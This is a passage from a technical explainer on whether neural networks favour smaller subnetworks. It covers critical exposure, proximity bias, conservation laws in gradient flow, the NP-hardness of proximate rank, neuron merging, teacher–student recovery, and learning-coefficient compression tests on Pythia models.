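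For D = 2 and L = 2 the bound is 18, so the theorem applies to activations of degree 19 or higher. For D = 3 and L = 3 the bound is 324, and the network's output is then a polynomial of degree at least 325², or 105,625. For D = 10 and L = 4 the bound is about 6.6 million. No one trains networks with such activations, so the theorem is evidence about practical networks only if high-degree polynomials are a good model for other activations. Researchers in this field take that as a working assumption.

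Some condition on the degree is necessary. With two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output, the typical rank is 3 when the activation is z². If the first neuron takes x as input, the second takes y, and the second is made inactive by setting its outgoing weight to zero, the rank is still 3. With z³, as in the earlier example, the rank falls at every subnetwork, so degree 3 is enough for this architecture and the bound of 18 is far from tight.

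The proof looks for weight changes that have no first-order effect. Let pᵢ be the polynomial that neuron i of the last hidden layer receives before it applies the activation, so that an output has the form Σ vᵢpᵢʳ. Suppose a small change of the weights alters vᵢ by mᵢ and pᵢ by hᵢ. It has no first-order effect if

Σ (mᵢpᵢʳ + r vᵢ pᵢ^(r−1) hᵢ) = 0

Every term contains a very high power of some pᵢ. Mason's theorem, the polynomial counterpart of the *abc* conjecture about whole numbers, limits the degrees of polynomials that sum to zero. If they have no common factor and no smaller group of them sums to zero, their highest degree is at most a fixed multiple of the total degree of their distinct factors. Raising pᵢ to the power r multiplies its degree by r but adds no new factors. For large r, the terms can therefore cancel only within each neuron, which requires hᵢ to be proportional to pᵢ.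 Such a change rescales the neuron's incoming weights and adjusts its outgoing weights to compensate. Since this is possible at every weight setting, it doesn't lower the rank below its typical value. In deeper networks the pᵢ may share factors, and controlling these at each layer makes the bound grow with depth.

### Critical for many targets

To connect these results with training, Shahverdi and colleagues call a set of weight settings *critically exposed* if it contains a critical point of the loss for every target in some open set. If the target is drawn from a distribution that covers the whole space, such a set contains a critical point with positive probability.

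They proved that subnetworks of fully connected networks have this property if the activation is a polynomial that is zero at zero and the spare neurons have zero incoming and outgoing weights. Such neurons receive no gradient, so every critical point of the smaller network is also a critical point of the larger one. For activations that are not zero at zero, they proved the same result by giving each spare neuron the incoming weights of another neuron.

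Counting dimensions explains why convolutional networks behave differently. Suppose the space of functions has ten dimensions, the full network's function set has four, and the smaller network's has two. A function is critical for a target if its error is perpendicular to every direction in which the weights can move the function to first order.

| Network | First-order directions at a subnetwork | Targets for which one function is critical | Targets for the whole smaller set |
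|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 2 | 8 dimensions | 2 + 8 = 10 dimensions |
| Convolutional | 4 | 6 dimensions | 2 + 6 = 8 dimensions |

In the fully connected network, the spare neuron contributes no first-order directions, so the targets fill a region of the ten-dimensional space. In a convolutional network with one filter per layer, a smaller network is one whose filters have zeros at an end. Shahverdi and colleagues proved that, for typical high-degree polynomial activations that are zero at zero, the Jacobian keeps its full rank at these smaller networks, except where the network computes the zero function. The targets then form a thin set, and a random target almost surely lies outside it. They cite as support a 2020 experiment by Blumenfeld, Gilboa and Soudry, in which convolutional networks that started with almost all weights at zero still learned well. But practical convolutional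 networks have many filters per layer, and these can be inactive or redundant, like neurons.

Graziani does not settle whether exceptional singularities are critically exposed. The dimension count suggests that they are not, because the Jacobian has full rank at the weight settings in Graziani's example.

Critical exposure is a weak form of bias. If the activation is zero at zero, setting every weight to zero in a network of two or more layers gives a critical point for every target, which is the greatest exposure possible. Yet training from small weights normally moves away from that point. The bias depends on whether the critical points are minima or saddles, which Shahverdi and colleagues explicitly leave open.

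### What a geometric preference requires

In *Do Neural Models Prefer Their Submodels?* (October 2026), Ribot, Alexandr and Seigal study this question using functions instead of weights. They ask when a function f from the smaller network is a *local best fit*, meaning that no nearby function in the larger network's function set is closer to the target than f.

The plane curves (t² − 1, t³ − t) and (t², t³) are both singular at the origin, the first because it crosses itself there and the second because it has a sharp tip. Shahverdi and colleagues use them to illustrate two sources of singular points in neural networks. The singular points of convolutional networks come from self-crossings, as in the first curve. In fully connected networks, singular points also arise where the Jacobian's rank drops, as it does at the tip of the second curve.

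Consider a target slightly to the left of the tip, at (−a, b) with a > 0. Its squared distance to the point (t², t³) is

a² + b² + 2at² − 2bt³ + t⁴ + t⁶

For small t, the term 2at² dominates the other terms in t, so the distance is smallest at t = 0. The tip is therefore a local best fit for every target in the region of the plane to its left. At the crossing, one can move in both directions along either branch. For any target other than the origin, at least one of these moves shortens the distance, so the crossing is a local best fit only for a target that lies on it.

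Ribot and colleagues make this precise with three definitions. The *tangent cone* at f contains every direction in which one can start moving from f within the function set. The *normal cone* contains every direction that makes an angle of at least 90 degrees with every direction in the tangent cone. The *local Voronoi cell* of f is the set of targets for which f is a local best fit. If f is a local best fit, the arrow from f to the target must lie in the normal cone, since otherwise a small move within the function set would bring f closer to the target.

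The function set has *proximity bias* toward a smaller network if the local Voronoi cells of that network's functions together contain an open set of targets. If the smaller network's functions form a set of lower dimension, smooth points can't produce this bias, because their normal cones have too few dimensions to fill an open set together. A singular point can produce it, but only if its normal cone is larger than at a smooth point. The tip meets this condition because its normal cone is a half-plane, but the crossing does not, because its normal cone is a single point.

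### Shallow networks and the target diag(3, 2, 1)

Ribot and colleagues proved that the geometry of the function set does not favour smaller networks when the network has one hidden layer, whatever the activation. A smaller network's function can be a local best fit within the larger network's function set only if it equals the target exactly. The theorem covers every target that sums of single-neuron functions can approximate.

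The proof is short. Let e be the error that remains when the smaller network computes f. Put the missing neuron back, let it compute a function g, and scale its output by a small number ε. The squared error becomes

‖e‖² − 2ε⟨e, g⟩ + ε²‖g‖²

where ⟨e, g⟩ is the inner product, which is zero when e and g are perpendicular. If it is not zero, a small ε of the right sign lowers the error, and outgoing weights can have either sign. The functions that single neurons compute span the whole space, so no non-zero error is perpendicular to all of them.

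The argument relies on the same directions that make subnetworks singular. A spare neuron adds many new directions, and the function can move both forwards and backwards along each one, so the function set near a subnetwork is more like the crossing than the tip. The Jacobian does not capture these directions when all the neuron's weights are zero, because small changes in two weights that multiply each other then have no first-order effect. In the ten-dimensional example, the new directions would span all ten dimensions, so the normal cone would have dimension zero and only targets in the smaller set itself would have a local best fit there.

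A network with three inputs, two hidden neurons with activation z² and no biases shows this in numbers. Its function is

f(x) = v₁(w₁·x)² + v₂(w₂·x)² = xᵀAx

where A is a symmetric 3×3 matrix of rank at most two. Let the target be the diagonal matrix diag(3, 2, 1), and let the loss be the sum of squared differences between the matrix entries. A theorem that Eckart and Young proved in 1936 says that the best fit of a given rank keeps the largest eigenvalues and drops the rest. The best fit with two neurons is diag(3, 2, 0), with a loss of 1, while the best fit with one neuron is diag(3, 0, 0), with a loss of 2² + 1² = 5.

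Suppose the first neuron computes diag(3, 0, 0) and all the weights of the second are zero. Now give the second neuron incoming weights (0, a, 0) and outgoing weight v. The middle entry of A becomes t = va², and the loss becomes

(2 − t)² + 1 = 5 − 4t + t²

With a = v = 0.1, t is 0.001 and the loss falls to about 4.996. With v = −0.1 it rises to about 5.004, so the subnetwork is a saddle. It is very flat because t is a product of three small numbers, which makes both the slope and the curvature zero in the second neuron's weights. Training can stall there for a long time, which supports the optimisation claim, but small moves from this point can still lower the loss.

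### Deep networks

In a deep network, later layers process a spare neuron's output before it reaches the network's output, so reactivating the neuron may be unable to correct some errors. Ribot and colleagues ruled out proximity bias in the following cases.

| Inactive neurons | Activation | Further condition |
|---|---|---|
| One in every hidden layer | Continuous | None |
| One in the last hidden layer | Polynomial | Earlier layers are wide |
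| One in the first hidden layer | Polynomial | The smaller function set has low dimension |
| One in any hidden layer | Polynomial | The layer's degree is at least the dimension of the smaller function set |
| One in any hidden layer | Analytic, and not polynomial in that layer | The inputs have a probability density |

The width condition is strict. With ten inputs, activation z² and two hidden layers, the first hidden layer needs at least 65 neurons, enough to produce every quadratic polynomial in the inputs. The last row has no width condition. It covers tanh, GELU and the logistic function, but not ReLU, which has a kink at zero. The shallow theorem and the table's first row apply to ReLU as well.

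The conclusions are stronger in the first two rows, where a smaller network is a local best fit only for targets that it computes exactly. In the other rows, it may also be a local best fit for other targets, but those targets don't fill any region of the space.

Little follows from the theorem of Kohn and colleagues, as its degree condition shows. For a network with three inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and three outputs, the theorem applies from degree 325. With biases, this network has 36 parameters, so its function set has dimension at most 36. The degree condition therefore holds with a wide margin, and the geometry does not favour a network with one neuron fewer.

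The question remains open for deep polynomial networks of low degree, although some of them have a proximity bias for a fairly trivial reason. One example has two inputs, three neurons in the first hidden layer, one in the second, one output and activation z³. The first layer passes on a sum of cubes, such as (x + 2y)³ + (3x − y)³. Every homogeneous cubic polynomial in two variables can be written as a sum of at most three such cubes, and an open set of them needs only two. A network with two neurons in the first layer therefore covers a substantial part of the same function set, and any target close enough to that part has its best fit there.

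Ribot and colleagues conjecture that this is the only kind of exception in polynomial networks, which would mean that inactive neurons give no proximity bias whenever removing them lowers the dimension of the function set. They tested a sufficient condition numerically on 10,768 networks with at most two inputs and at most three neurons per hidden layer. Removing neurons lowered the dimension in 7,698 of these, and the condition held in every one. Apart from sets of constant functions, which a separate argument covers, it also held on tens of thousands of special subsets, such as those with further zero weights or equal neurons. These computations do not prove the conjecture and cover only tiny networks, but they suggest that any counterexample would have to be unusual.

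For convolutional networks with one filter per layer, Ribot and colleagues found no preference for smaller filters either.

### One-sided boundaries in attention

Ribot and colleagues also studied *lightning self-attention*, which is attention without the usual softmax normalisation. When the input has several tokens, lowering the rank of the matrix that combines queries and keys gives no preference for the simpler layer. Proximity bias is generally absent in this setting, except when the head has a single output and the query–key matrix has rank one.

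With value vector v, key vector k and query vector q, this head's output for token xᵢ is

(q·xᵢ) Σⱼ (v·xⱼ)(k·xⱼ)

The product (v·x)(k·x) equals ((v + k)·x/2)² − ((v − k)·x/2)². If v and k are parallel, the two squares combine into one, with a positive or negative sign.

If the target contains a sum of two squares, the head can match the larger one but can't add a second positive square. Separating v and k adds a negative square, which worsens the fit, so the head fits best when they are parallel. The functions with parallel v and k form a one-sided boundary of the function set, much like the end of a line segment, which is the closest point on the segment to every target beyond it. For vectors with at least two entries, Ribot and colleagues proved that a best fit lies on this boundary for an open set of targets.

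A similar boundary appears when the input is a single token. If the query–key matrix has rank at most *a*, the layer can use at most *a* positive squares and at most *a* negative squares. When *a* is at least 2 and less than half the input dimension, there is a proximity bias toward functions with one square fewer than the maximum. If the rank has no limit and there are several outputs, the function set still has singular points, but there is no bias toward them. The bias comes from a one-sided restriction rather than from singularity alone.

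To see whether softmax attention behaves similarly, Ribot and colleagues trained both versions 30 times on inputs of two tokens with two entries each. The target was a sum of two squares with strengths 1 and 0.2, and the heads started with strengths 1 and −0.05. Over 500 steps of the Adam optimiser, the ratio of the weaker strength to the stronger fell quickly to zero without softmax and fell more slowly with it.

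This suggests that some of the preference remains after normalisation. But the test is narrow, because the target came from the region where the theory predicts a preference and the starting ratio was already only 0.05. Attention heads in practical language models have much higher rank and many outputs, and the theory without softmax predicts no preference for such heads when there are several tokens.

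### From critical to attracting

The theorems of Kohn and colleagues and of Ribot and colleagues are compatible. The disagreement is over whether a critical point explains where training ends. Near a subnetwork, the constraint that Kohn and colleagues describe keeps the weights from moving in certain directions, but it does not move them toward the subnetwork.

Kohn and colleagues also argue that λ equals half the Jacobian's rank when the loss is exactly quadratic around a solution, which would make the Bayesian posterior favour low rank. But the loss usually isn't quadratic near a subnetwork. For the dead tanh neuron described earlier, the rank is 2 but λ is 3/2, not 1. Kohn and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis is not dynamical, so the theorem alone does not establish the simplicity claim.

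A function can fail to be a local best fit while the weights that compute it are still a local minimum. Ribot and colleagues therefore infer a saddle only where the parametrisation map is *locally open*, meaning that small changes to the weights can reach every nearby function.

The diag(3, 2, 1) example shows what can go wrong otherwise. If the first neuron again computes diag(3, 0, 0) and the second has zero incoming weights and an outgoing weight of −1, the function is the same as before. Adding a small positive amount to the middle entry would lower the loss, but the second neuron can add only negative amounts until its outgoing weight rises past zero. Under this restriction, A has at most one positive eigenvalue, and no such matrix has a loss below 5. This weight setting is therefore a local minimum, although its function is not a local best fit. The restriction is one-sided, as in attention,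 but it comes from the current sign of a weight rather than from the architecture.

Gradient flow can't always remove the restriction. For a neuron with activation z², it keeps |w|² − 2v² constant, where w is the incoming weight vector and v the outgoing weight. If this quantity is negative, v can never reach zero, so a negative v stays negative. For example, if |w| = 0.1 and v = −1 at the start, the quantity is −1.99 and the loss never falls below 5. An open set of starting weights can thus lead, without any noise, to a network with an effective width of one, and this smaller network fits worse.

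A related law limits which subnetworks gradient flow can reach in ReLU networks. For each hidden neuron, the sum of squared incoming weights minus the sum of squared outgoing weights stays constant. In *Topology and Geometry of the Learning Space of ReLU Networks*, Nurisso, Leroy and colleagues (2026) describe the set of weights that satisfy this law at every hidden neuron, for general feed-forward architectures. They found that the singularities of this set correspond to disconnected parts of the network, and proved that gradient flow from typical starting weights can't reach these singularities.

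A neuron's weights can all reach zero only if its conserved difference is zero, and with random starting weights it almost surely isn't. Suppose the incoming weights start at 0.3 and 0.4 and the single outgoing weight at 0.6. The sum of the squared incoming weights minus the squared outgoing weight is then 0.25 − 0.36 = −0.11. The incoming weights can still shrink to zero, which would make the neuron inactive, but the outgoing weight can't fall below about 0.33 in size. With weight decay, the difference is no longer conserved and shrinks exponentially. Nurisso and colleagues add a penalty to the loss to drive networks into the singular configurations on purpose.

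Any bias toward smaller networks must therefore come from something other than the shape of the function set, apart from exceptions such as one-sided boundaries. Ribot and colleagues suggest training dynamics and structure in the target as the likely sources. Shahverdi and colleagues point to noise, which can make a critical point attract training trajectories, but only if the noise is strong enough to overcome the average gradient. Small initial weights can bring training close to saddles with few active units, and training ends with few active units if those are enough to fit the data.

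Proximity bias is also of little use when a network can fit all its training data. On a finite dataset, a function amounts to a list of outputs, one for each example. If networks with 99 neurons and networks with 100 can both produce any such list, their function sets are identical on that dataset. Proximity bias then holds trivially, because every target has a perfect fit in both sets. For large networks, the simplicity claim is about which of the many perfect fits training finds, and proximity bias doesn't predict that.

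## Compressing trained networks by finding nearby singular configurations

To test the compression claim, one needs a way to detect spare neurons and a measure of how far a network is from having any. Both exist for tanh networks with one hidden layer, because Sussmann's theorem lists every way in which a neuron can be spare. Let the network be

f(x) = d + Σ vᵢ tanh(uᵢx + cᵢ)

where cᵢ is the bias of neuron i and d is the output bias. The network is *reducible*, meaning that fewer neurons could compute the same function, exactly when at least one of these conditions holds:

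| Condition | How to remove a neuron |
|---|---|
| vᵢ = 0 | Delete neuron i |
| uᵢ = 0 | Delete neuron i and add vᵢ tanh(cᵢ) to d |
| uᵢ = uⱼ and cᵢ = cⱼ | Merge the two neurons and add their outgoing weights |
| uᵢ = −uⱼ and cᵢ = −cⱼ | Merge the two neurons and subtract one outgoing weight from the other |

For example, 2 tanh(x) − tanh(−x) + 0.5 tanh(0·x) has three neurons. The third always outputs zero, so we can delete it. The second has the opposite incoming weight to the first, so we can merge the two into one neuron with outgoing weight 2 − (−1) = 3. The network therefore equals 3 tanh(x). If the third neuron had a bias of 1, it would contribute a constant 0.5 tanh(1) ≈ 0.38, which we could add to the output bias before deleting the neuron.

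Farrugia-Roberts (2023), in *Proximity to Losslessly Compressible Parameters*, turned these conditions into an algorithm that always finds the smallest equivalent network:

1. Delete every neuron with zero incoming weight and add its constant output to d.
2. Wherever uᵢ is negative, flip the signs of uᵢ, cᵢ and vᵢ together, which leaves the function unchanged. Then sort the neurons by incoming weight and bias, and merge identical ones.
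3. Delete every merged neuron whose total outgoing weight is zero.

Deletion has to come after merging because the outgoing weights of twins can cancel. In 2 tanh(x) − 2 tanh(x), both outgoing weights are nonzero but they sum to zero. None of the four conditions holds for the neurons that remain, so by Sussmann's theorem no smaller network computes the same function. Sorting is the slowest step and takes time proportional to h log h for h neurons. Farrugia-Roberts calls the number of remaining neurons, or effective width, the *rank* of the weight setting. It is unrelated to the rank of the Jacobian.

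### Networks that are almost reducible

Two neurons in a trained network almost never have exactly equal weights. Farrugia-Roberts therefore defines the *proximate rank* at radius ε as the smallest effective width of any network whose weights and biases each differ from the current ones by at most ε. Suppose two neurons have incoming weights 1.00 and 1.15, no biases, and outgoing weights of 1. At radius 0.1, we can move both incoming weights to 1.075 and merge the neurons, so the proximate rank is 1.

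A faster, approximate version of the algorithm gives an upper bound. It deletes neurons whose incoming weights are within ε of zero, then groups the others one at a time. Each neuron joins an existing group if its incoming weight and bias are both within ε of those of the group's first member, and otherwise starts a new group. Finally, the algorithm deletes any group of m neurons whose total outgoing weight is at most mε in size, because changing each outgoing weight by up to ε can bring the total to zero. The upper bound is the number of groups left.

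In the two-neuron example the bound is 2, because the incoming weights are 0.15 apart and the calculation doesn't allow either to move to a midpoint. A low bound therefore guarantees that a much smaller network is nearby, but there may be one even when the bound is high. The calculation takes little compute, since a layer of 1,000 neurons has only about 500,000 pairs to compare.

### Why the exact proximate rank is hard to compute

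Farrugia-Roberts proved that deciding whether the proximate rank is at most r is *NP-complete*. This means that a proposed solution can be checked quickly, but any method that solved every case quickly would also give a fast method for a large class of other problems, including many that people have tried and failed to solve quickly. No such method exists unless P = NP.

The proof starts from the problem of deciding whether r axis-aligned squares of side 2ε can cover h given points in the plane. It then turns this problem into a neural network as follows.

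1. Shift all the points together so that every coordinate is at least 2ε.
2. Make one neuron for each point, with the horizontal coordinate as its incoming weight and the vertical coordinate as its bias.
3. Give every neuron an outgoing weight of 2ε.

No weight can now reach zero within the radius ε, and no two neurons can become opposites or cancel, so merging neurons is the only way to reduce the effective width. A group of neurons can merge exactly when one square covers all their points. The proximate rank is therefore at most r exactly when r squares can cover all the points.

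The covering puzzle is NP-complete because points can be arranged like a circuit diagram to represent a logical formula, so that a small cover exists only if some choice of true and false values satisfies the formula. Farrugia-Roberts illustrates this with a formula that becomes 68 points, which 34 squares can cover. A second proof instead uses outgoing weights to encode the problem of finding a set of numbers with a given sum.

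This result concerns the worst case. The networks in the proof sit precisely between many smaller ones, and nothing suggests that training produces such arrangements. Farrugia-Roberts points out that clustering data is also NP-hard in general, yet simple methods often do it well. Pruning also requires only a network that is small enough and still accurate, not the smallest possible one. Still, the theorem means that a nearby small network may exist even when an efficient method fails to find one.

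In practice, a more serious difficulty is that the proximate rank measures distance in weights, not in outputs. Consider the pair

50 tanh(1.01x) − 50 tanh(0.99x)

Moving both incoming weights to 1 makes the neurons cancel, so the proximate rank at radius 0.01 is zero. But the original pair computes roughly x·sech²(x), which reaches about 0.45, while the merged pair outputs zero. Pairs like this form in the channels to infinity described by Martinelli and colleagues. A small enough change in the weights always changes the function only slightly on a bounded set of inputs, but how small it has to be depends on the size of the other weights.

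Width causes a similar problem. In an untrained network with 1,000 hidden neurons, typical outgoing weights are around 0.03. A perturbation of radius 0.05 can set nearly all of them to zero at once, so the proximate rank is close to zero, even though 1,000 small contributions can add up to a substantial output. A low proximate rank is evidence for the compression claim only if the radius is small compared with the weights and untrained networks of the same size have a higher proximate rank.

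### Merging neurons without further training

Two identical neurons can be merged into one without changing the network's output by adding their outgoing weights. If each has an outgoing weight of 1.5, the merged neuron has a weight of 3, whereas simply deleting one of them would halve their joint output. A pruning method that ranks neurons by the size of their weights would treat both as important, even though one is redundant.

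Kuniya and Ohkubo (2026), in *Neuron merging via inverse-activation regression for post-training compression of sigmoid neural networks*, compared deletion and merging in networks with hidden layers of 1,024 neurons. They trained ten networks on MNIST and did no training after compression. To choose which neurons to merge, they sorted them into clusters, using either the neurons' weights or their outputs on a sample of images. They then replaced each cluster with one neuron, and tried two ways of building it:

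- averaging the incoming weights of the cluster
- averaging the cluster's outputs on each image, applying the inverse of the sigmoid, and fitting incoming weights to the result by least squares

Merging neurons kept accuracy higher than deleting them under strong compression. The best combination used weights to form the clusters and outputs to build the replacement neurons. Even random noise images worked reasonably well for building the replacements, though not for forming the clusters. The pattern was similar but weaker on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small clothing images. Plain averaging did well there at moderate compression.

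The advantage of fitting outputs suggests that many of the merged neurons were not nearly identical. Averaging incoming weights averages the neurons' inputs to the sigmoid, which is close to averaging their outputs when the neurons are similar but can give a different result when they are not. If two neurons output 0.9 and 0.7 on some image, the merged neuron outputs about 0.82, close to their average of 0.80. If they output 0.99 and 0.50, it outputs about 0.91, well above their average of 0.745. Kuniya and Ohkubo's methods also combined the outgoing weights differently, so the incoming weights may not account for the whole difference.

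Some researchers use *condensation* to mean the tendency of neurons in a layer to group together during training until the members of each group compute the same function, up to scale. According to *An overview of condensation phenomenon in deep learning* (2025), merging the neurons in each group is a natural way to shrink such a network, but it can harm performance when the groups are incomplete. Further training can repair some of the damage. The overview describes condensation as common in nonlinear training, though its extreme form may not occur in every case.

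### Recovering a small network from several large ones

Merging is easiest to assess when the right answer is known in advance. *Expand-and-Cluster* (Martinelli, Şimşek and colleagues, 2023) trained large "student" networks to imitate a smaller "teacher", then tried to recover the teacher's exact size and weights from the students.

They first worked out what the neurons can do in a student network that imitates its teacher perfectly. Some copy a teacher neuron, either alone or as a group of duplicates. The rest cancel each other out or contribute a constant. With activations such as ReLU, GELU and softplus, neurons with opposite incoming weights can also combine into a linear function, a redundancy not on Sussmann's list for tanh.

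In practice, students never match the teacher perfectly, and their surplus neurons can have incoming weights that point in any direction. The method therefore trains several students from different random starts and looks for incoming weights that appear in most of them, since neurons that copy the teacher recur across students and surplus ones seldom do. It keeps one neuron from each large cluster, fits a linear correction if the activation needs one, and then trains the smaller network further.

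In artificial tasks, the method recovered 118 of 150 teachers from students four times as wide. The recovered network was exactly the teacher's size in 111 of these cases and had at most four extra neurons in the other seven. Martinelli and colleagues also used teachers trained on images. For some of these, the table gives approximate sizes and the root-mean-square difference between the recovered network's outputs and the teacher's.

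| Data and activation | Teacher | Each student | Recovered | Output error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, sigmoid | 256 | 1,024 | 276 | 0.0008 |
| MNIST, tanh | 128 | 512 | 133 | 0.0017 |
| MNIST, ReLU | 64 | 256 | 72 | 0.0082 |
| Fashion-MNIST, softplus | 64 | 256 | 82 | 0.0037 |
| CIFAR-10, ReLU | 64 | 256 | 123 | 0.0023 |

Most of the recovered networks were close to the teacher's size, but the last was almost twice as large. The method also recovered a teacher with three hidden layers of 30 neurons, though the recovered network had four extra neurons in the last layer. In a test on MNIST, none of three standard pruning methods reached the teacher's size while keeping the error low.

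These experiments show that training can bring large networks close to weight settings with many spare neurons, but the task forced this outcome. A network with 512 neurons is reducible if it computes exactly the same function as one with 128, so any student that imitates the teacher almost perfectly must come close to computing a reducible function. Networks trained on photographs or text have no known small teacher, and good performance doesn't force them to have spare neurons.

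The artificial tasks also suggest another reason engineers can often shrink networks. When a teacher had four neurons and four inputs, none of 20 students with four neurons learned it perfectly, but the method recovered it exactly from students with 8, 16 or 32 neurons. Extra neurons can make training easier even if the final function doesn't need them. This could explain why people train networks that are larger than necessary, even if gradient descent doesn't tend to prefer small ones.

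### The learning coefficient as a description length

Singular configurations can also be related to compression by counting bits instead of neurons. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) starts from the *minimum description length* principle, which judges a model by how briefly one can describe the data using it. A sender first transmits a description of a probability distribution and then the data, in a code based on that distribution. A more precise description takes more bits but lets the sender encode the data in fewer.

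Urdshals and colleagues proved that some code of this kind exceeds the length of the ideal code, which uses the true distribution, by only

λ log n − (m−1) log log n + a bounded term

where n is the number of samples, λ is the learning coefficient and m its multiplicity. This is the same expression as the complexity part of Watanabe's free energy, and it comes from the same volume law. With n samples, it isn't worth describing the distribution more precisely than an error of about 1/n, and the length of the description depends on how much of weight space lies within that error.

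For the two-neuron tanh network, λ is 2 when the target needs both neurons and 5/4 when it needs only one. With a million samples, the leading term is about 40 bits in the first case and 25 in the second. The proof assumes a finite set of possible outcomes, independent samples, and a true distribution that the network can represent exactly. Urdshals and colleagues expect the proof to extend to continuous outcomes, but they call the independence assumption a severe weakness for language.

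The theorem says that a short code exists. It doesn't say that any practical method comes close to it. For *quantisation*, which rounds every weight to one of a limited number of values, Urdshals and colleagues give only an informal argument. If there are d weights, each on a grid with spacing h, a grid cell has a volume of about h^d. Setting this equal to the volume of weights with excess loss below ε gives

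bits per weight ≈ (λ/d) log₂(1/ε)

But a cell can have a small enough volume and still not fit. For example, if the outgoing weights v₁ and v₂ of twin neurons must add up to a, the excess loss is (v₁ + v₂ − a)². For these two weights λ = ½, and at ε = 10⁻⁶ the formula gives 5 bits per weight. However, the sum must be correct to within 0.001, so rounding the weights separately takes about 10 bits each. Merging the neurons first leaves a single weight that needs about 10 bits, an average of 5 for each of the original two. Ordinary rounding can't exploit this redundancy because it doesn't use the freedom to shift weight from one twin to the other.

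### Tests on language models

Urdshals and colleagues compared compressibility with the estimated λ in the Pythia language models, which were all trained on the same data in the same order. They tested models with between 14 million and 6.9 billion weights, at checkpoints from 2,000 to 90,000 training steps. At each checkpoint they looked for the strongest compression that raised the loss by no more than 0.5. An increase of 0.5 is large, lowering the probability of the correct next token by about 40% on a typical example.

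| Method | Relation to the estimated λ |
|---|---|
| Rounding weights to fewer values | Close to linear over selected checkpoints, R² of 0.98 or more |
| Replacing weight matrices with lower-rank ones | Higher estimates mostly meant less compression; flat late in training for the largest model |
| Adding noise proportional to each weight | Higher estimates mostly meant less tolerance for noise |
| Adding the same amount of noise to every weight | No simple relation |
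| Deleting random attention heads, then retraining | Results too irregular to plot against λ |

The relation for rounding is strong but hard to interpret. The required number of values and λ both rise during training, and Urdshals and colleagues found that plotting the number of values against training step looks similar to plotting it against λ. A model that has learned more is likely to be harder to compress for many reasons, so the correlation does not show that degeneracy determines compressibility. The linear fits also leave out some checkpoints. The formula predicts that the number of bits should grow linearly with λ, but in the experiments the number of values grew linearly, and that number doubles with each extra bit.

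The sizes do not match either. The estimates of λ are in the hundreds for models with millions to billions of weights. If λ were 500 for the largest model, the formula would give less than a ten-millionth of a bit per weight at the tolerance Urdshals and colleagues used. They acknowledge that their estimates of λ probably differ from the true values. Their tolerance of 0.5 is also too large for the volume law, which holds only for small ε.

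Deleting attention heads, the compression method closest to removing spare units, gave the least useful results. The heads were chosen at random, which is a poor way to find spare ones. So the Pythia experiments support a link between estimated λ and sensitivity to small errors in the weights, but provide little information about whether the models are near smaller subnetworks.

Later work shows how much a network's measured complexity depends on the compression method. According to *Requential Coding* (2026), a weak method can make larger models appear more complex when they are actually more compressible. *Characterizing Learning in Deep Neural Networks using Tractable Algorithmic Complexity Analysis* (2026) finds more regularity in the most significant binary digits of the weights than in the others, and proposes using such measurements to decide how far to round the weights. Such patterns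 allow the weights to be stored in less space even when no neuron is redundant.

### Redundancy without spare neurons

Low precision and low rank can each make a network compressible even when it is far from any subnetwork. The weights of a two-neuron network at an isolated minimum, with no degenerate directions, can still be rounded to some extent, because a small error in each weight changes the output only slightly. A 1,000×1,000 weight matrix of rank 10 can be stored as 20,000 numbers instead of a million, even though all 1,000 neurons in a nonlinear layer may compute different functions. Low rank means that fewer neurons would be enough only if the network is linear.

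A network can also have a neuron that is redundant on the data but not on all inputs. Suppose all inputs lie between −1 and 1, and a layer contains ReLU(x + 10), ReLU(2x + 10) and ReLU(3x + 10). All three neurons are active on these inputs, so they are linear there, and the third equals twice the second minus the first. We can delete the third neuron and adjust the outgoing weights of the other two without changing any output on the data. But its incoming weight is far from the others, and the three functions differ for large negative inputs, so the weights are not near a reducible setting.

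*Linearity-based neural network compression* (Dobler and Lemmerich, 2025) uses the fact that ReLU neurons active on almost every input behave linearly, so one layer can be merged into the next. The method reduced most of the tested models to a quarter of their size without loss. It interfered very little with ordinary pruning when the two were combined, which suggests that they remove different kinds of redundancy.

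*Functional Degeneracy in Neural Networks* (Matveev, Esser and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct test of where the redundancy lies. It ranks the directions in weight space by how strongly a small move along each one changes the trained network's outputs, then rebuilds the network from zero, restoring only the part of its weights that lies along the top k directions. The smallest k that brings the error below a chosen threshold is the *behavioural recovery rank*.

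In their main experiment, Matveev and colleagues used ReLU students with 3 to 20 hidden neurons and a teacher with 10. Each extra neuron adds 21 weights. The recovery rank grew by 10.8 directions per added neuron below the teacher's width, but by only 1.7 above it. They estimated from the data that the growth slowed at a width of 9.5. But the number of weights that standard pruning had to keep continued to grow. They conclude that the extra redundancy is spread over combinations of weights and isn't visible in individual weights or neurons.

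Another experiment in the same paper weakens this conclusion for neurons. When Matveev and colleagues refitted the output layer by least squares after every deletion, the number of weights left after neuron pruning stopped growing with the student's width. Even with refitting, pruning individual weights still left more in wider students. The neuron result would be expected if the wider students contained near-twins, because refitting can transfer a deleted neuron's outgoing weight to its twin. But it would also be expected if a deleted neuron's output were a combination of several dissimilar neurons' outputs, as in the ReLU example. The experiment therefore shows that neurons were redundant on the data, but not that the weights were near a subnetwork.

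On MNIST, by contrast, the recovery rank kept growing roughly in proportion to the number of weights, even though networks with two hidden layers of 32 to 160 neurons reached similar accuracies, between 95.3% and 97.1%. By this measure, the wider networks did not consist of a small network plus unused directions. The experiment used only one run per width, and its highest accuracy threshold was 92%, close to what a linear classifier achieves. Rescaling a ReLU neuron's weights can also change the recovery rank without changing the function. In the teacher–student task, the recovery rank kept growing with width at tight error thresholds.

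Matveev and colleagues trained all these networks without weight decay. Weight decay can bring neurons together, so their results might be different with it. Their directions also aren't a practical way to compress a network, since storing a single direction takes as many numbers as storing the whole network.

### How close trained networks come to reducible ones

Few researchers have measured this directly. Martinelli and colleagues found exact twins in 10% to 30% of runs with small bias-free networks, but almost never in networks with biases. In larger networks, the clearest evidence is still the clusters of nearly identical neurons that Chen and colleagues found in some layers of VGG-16 and ResNet-18. Farrugia-Roberts also cites 2021 work in which Casper and co-authors found many neurons with weak or strongly correlated outputs in trained networks and could remove them with little effect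 on performance. Their removal steps resemble Sussmann's, but correlated outputs on the data don't imply similar weights.

Farrugia-Roberts leaves open how often the compressibility of practical networks comes from a low proximate rank, and no study appears to have measured the proximate rank of a large language model. Computing an upper bound would be feasible, because the grouping method also works on single layers of larger networks, and a layer with 10,000 neurons has about 50 million pairs to compare.

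## Simplicity when singularities are removed or play no part

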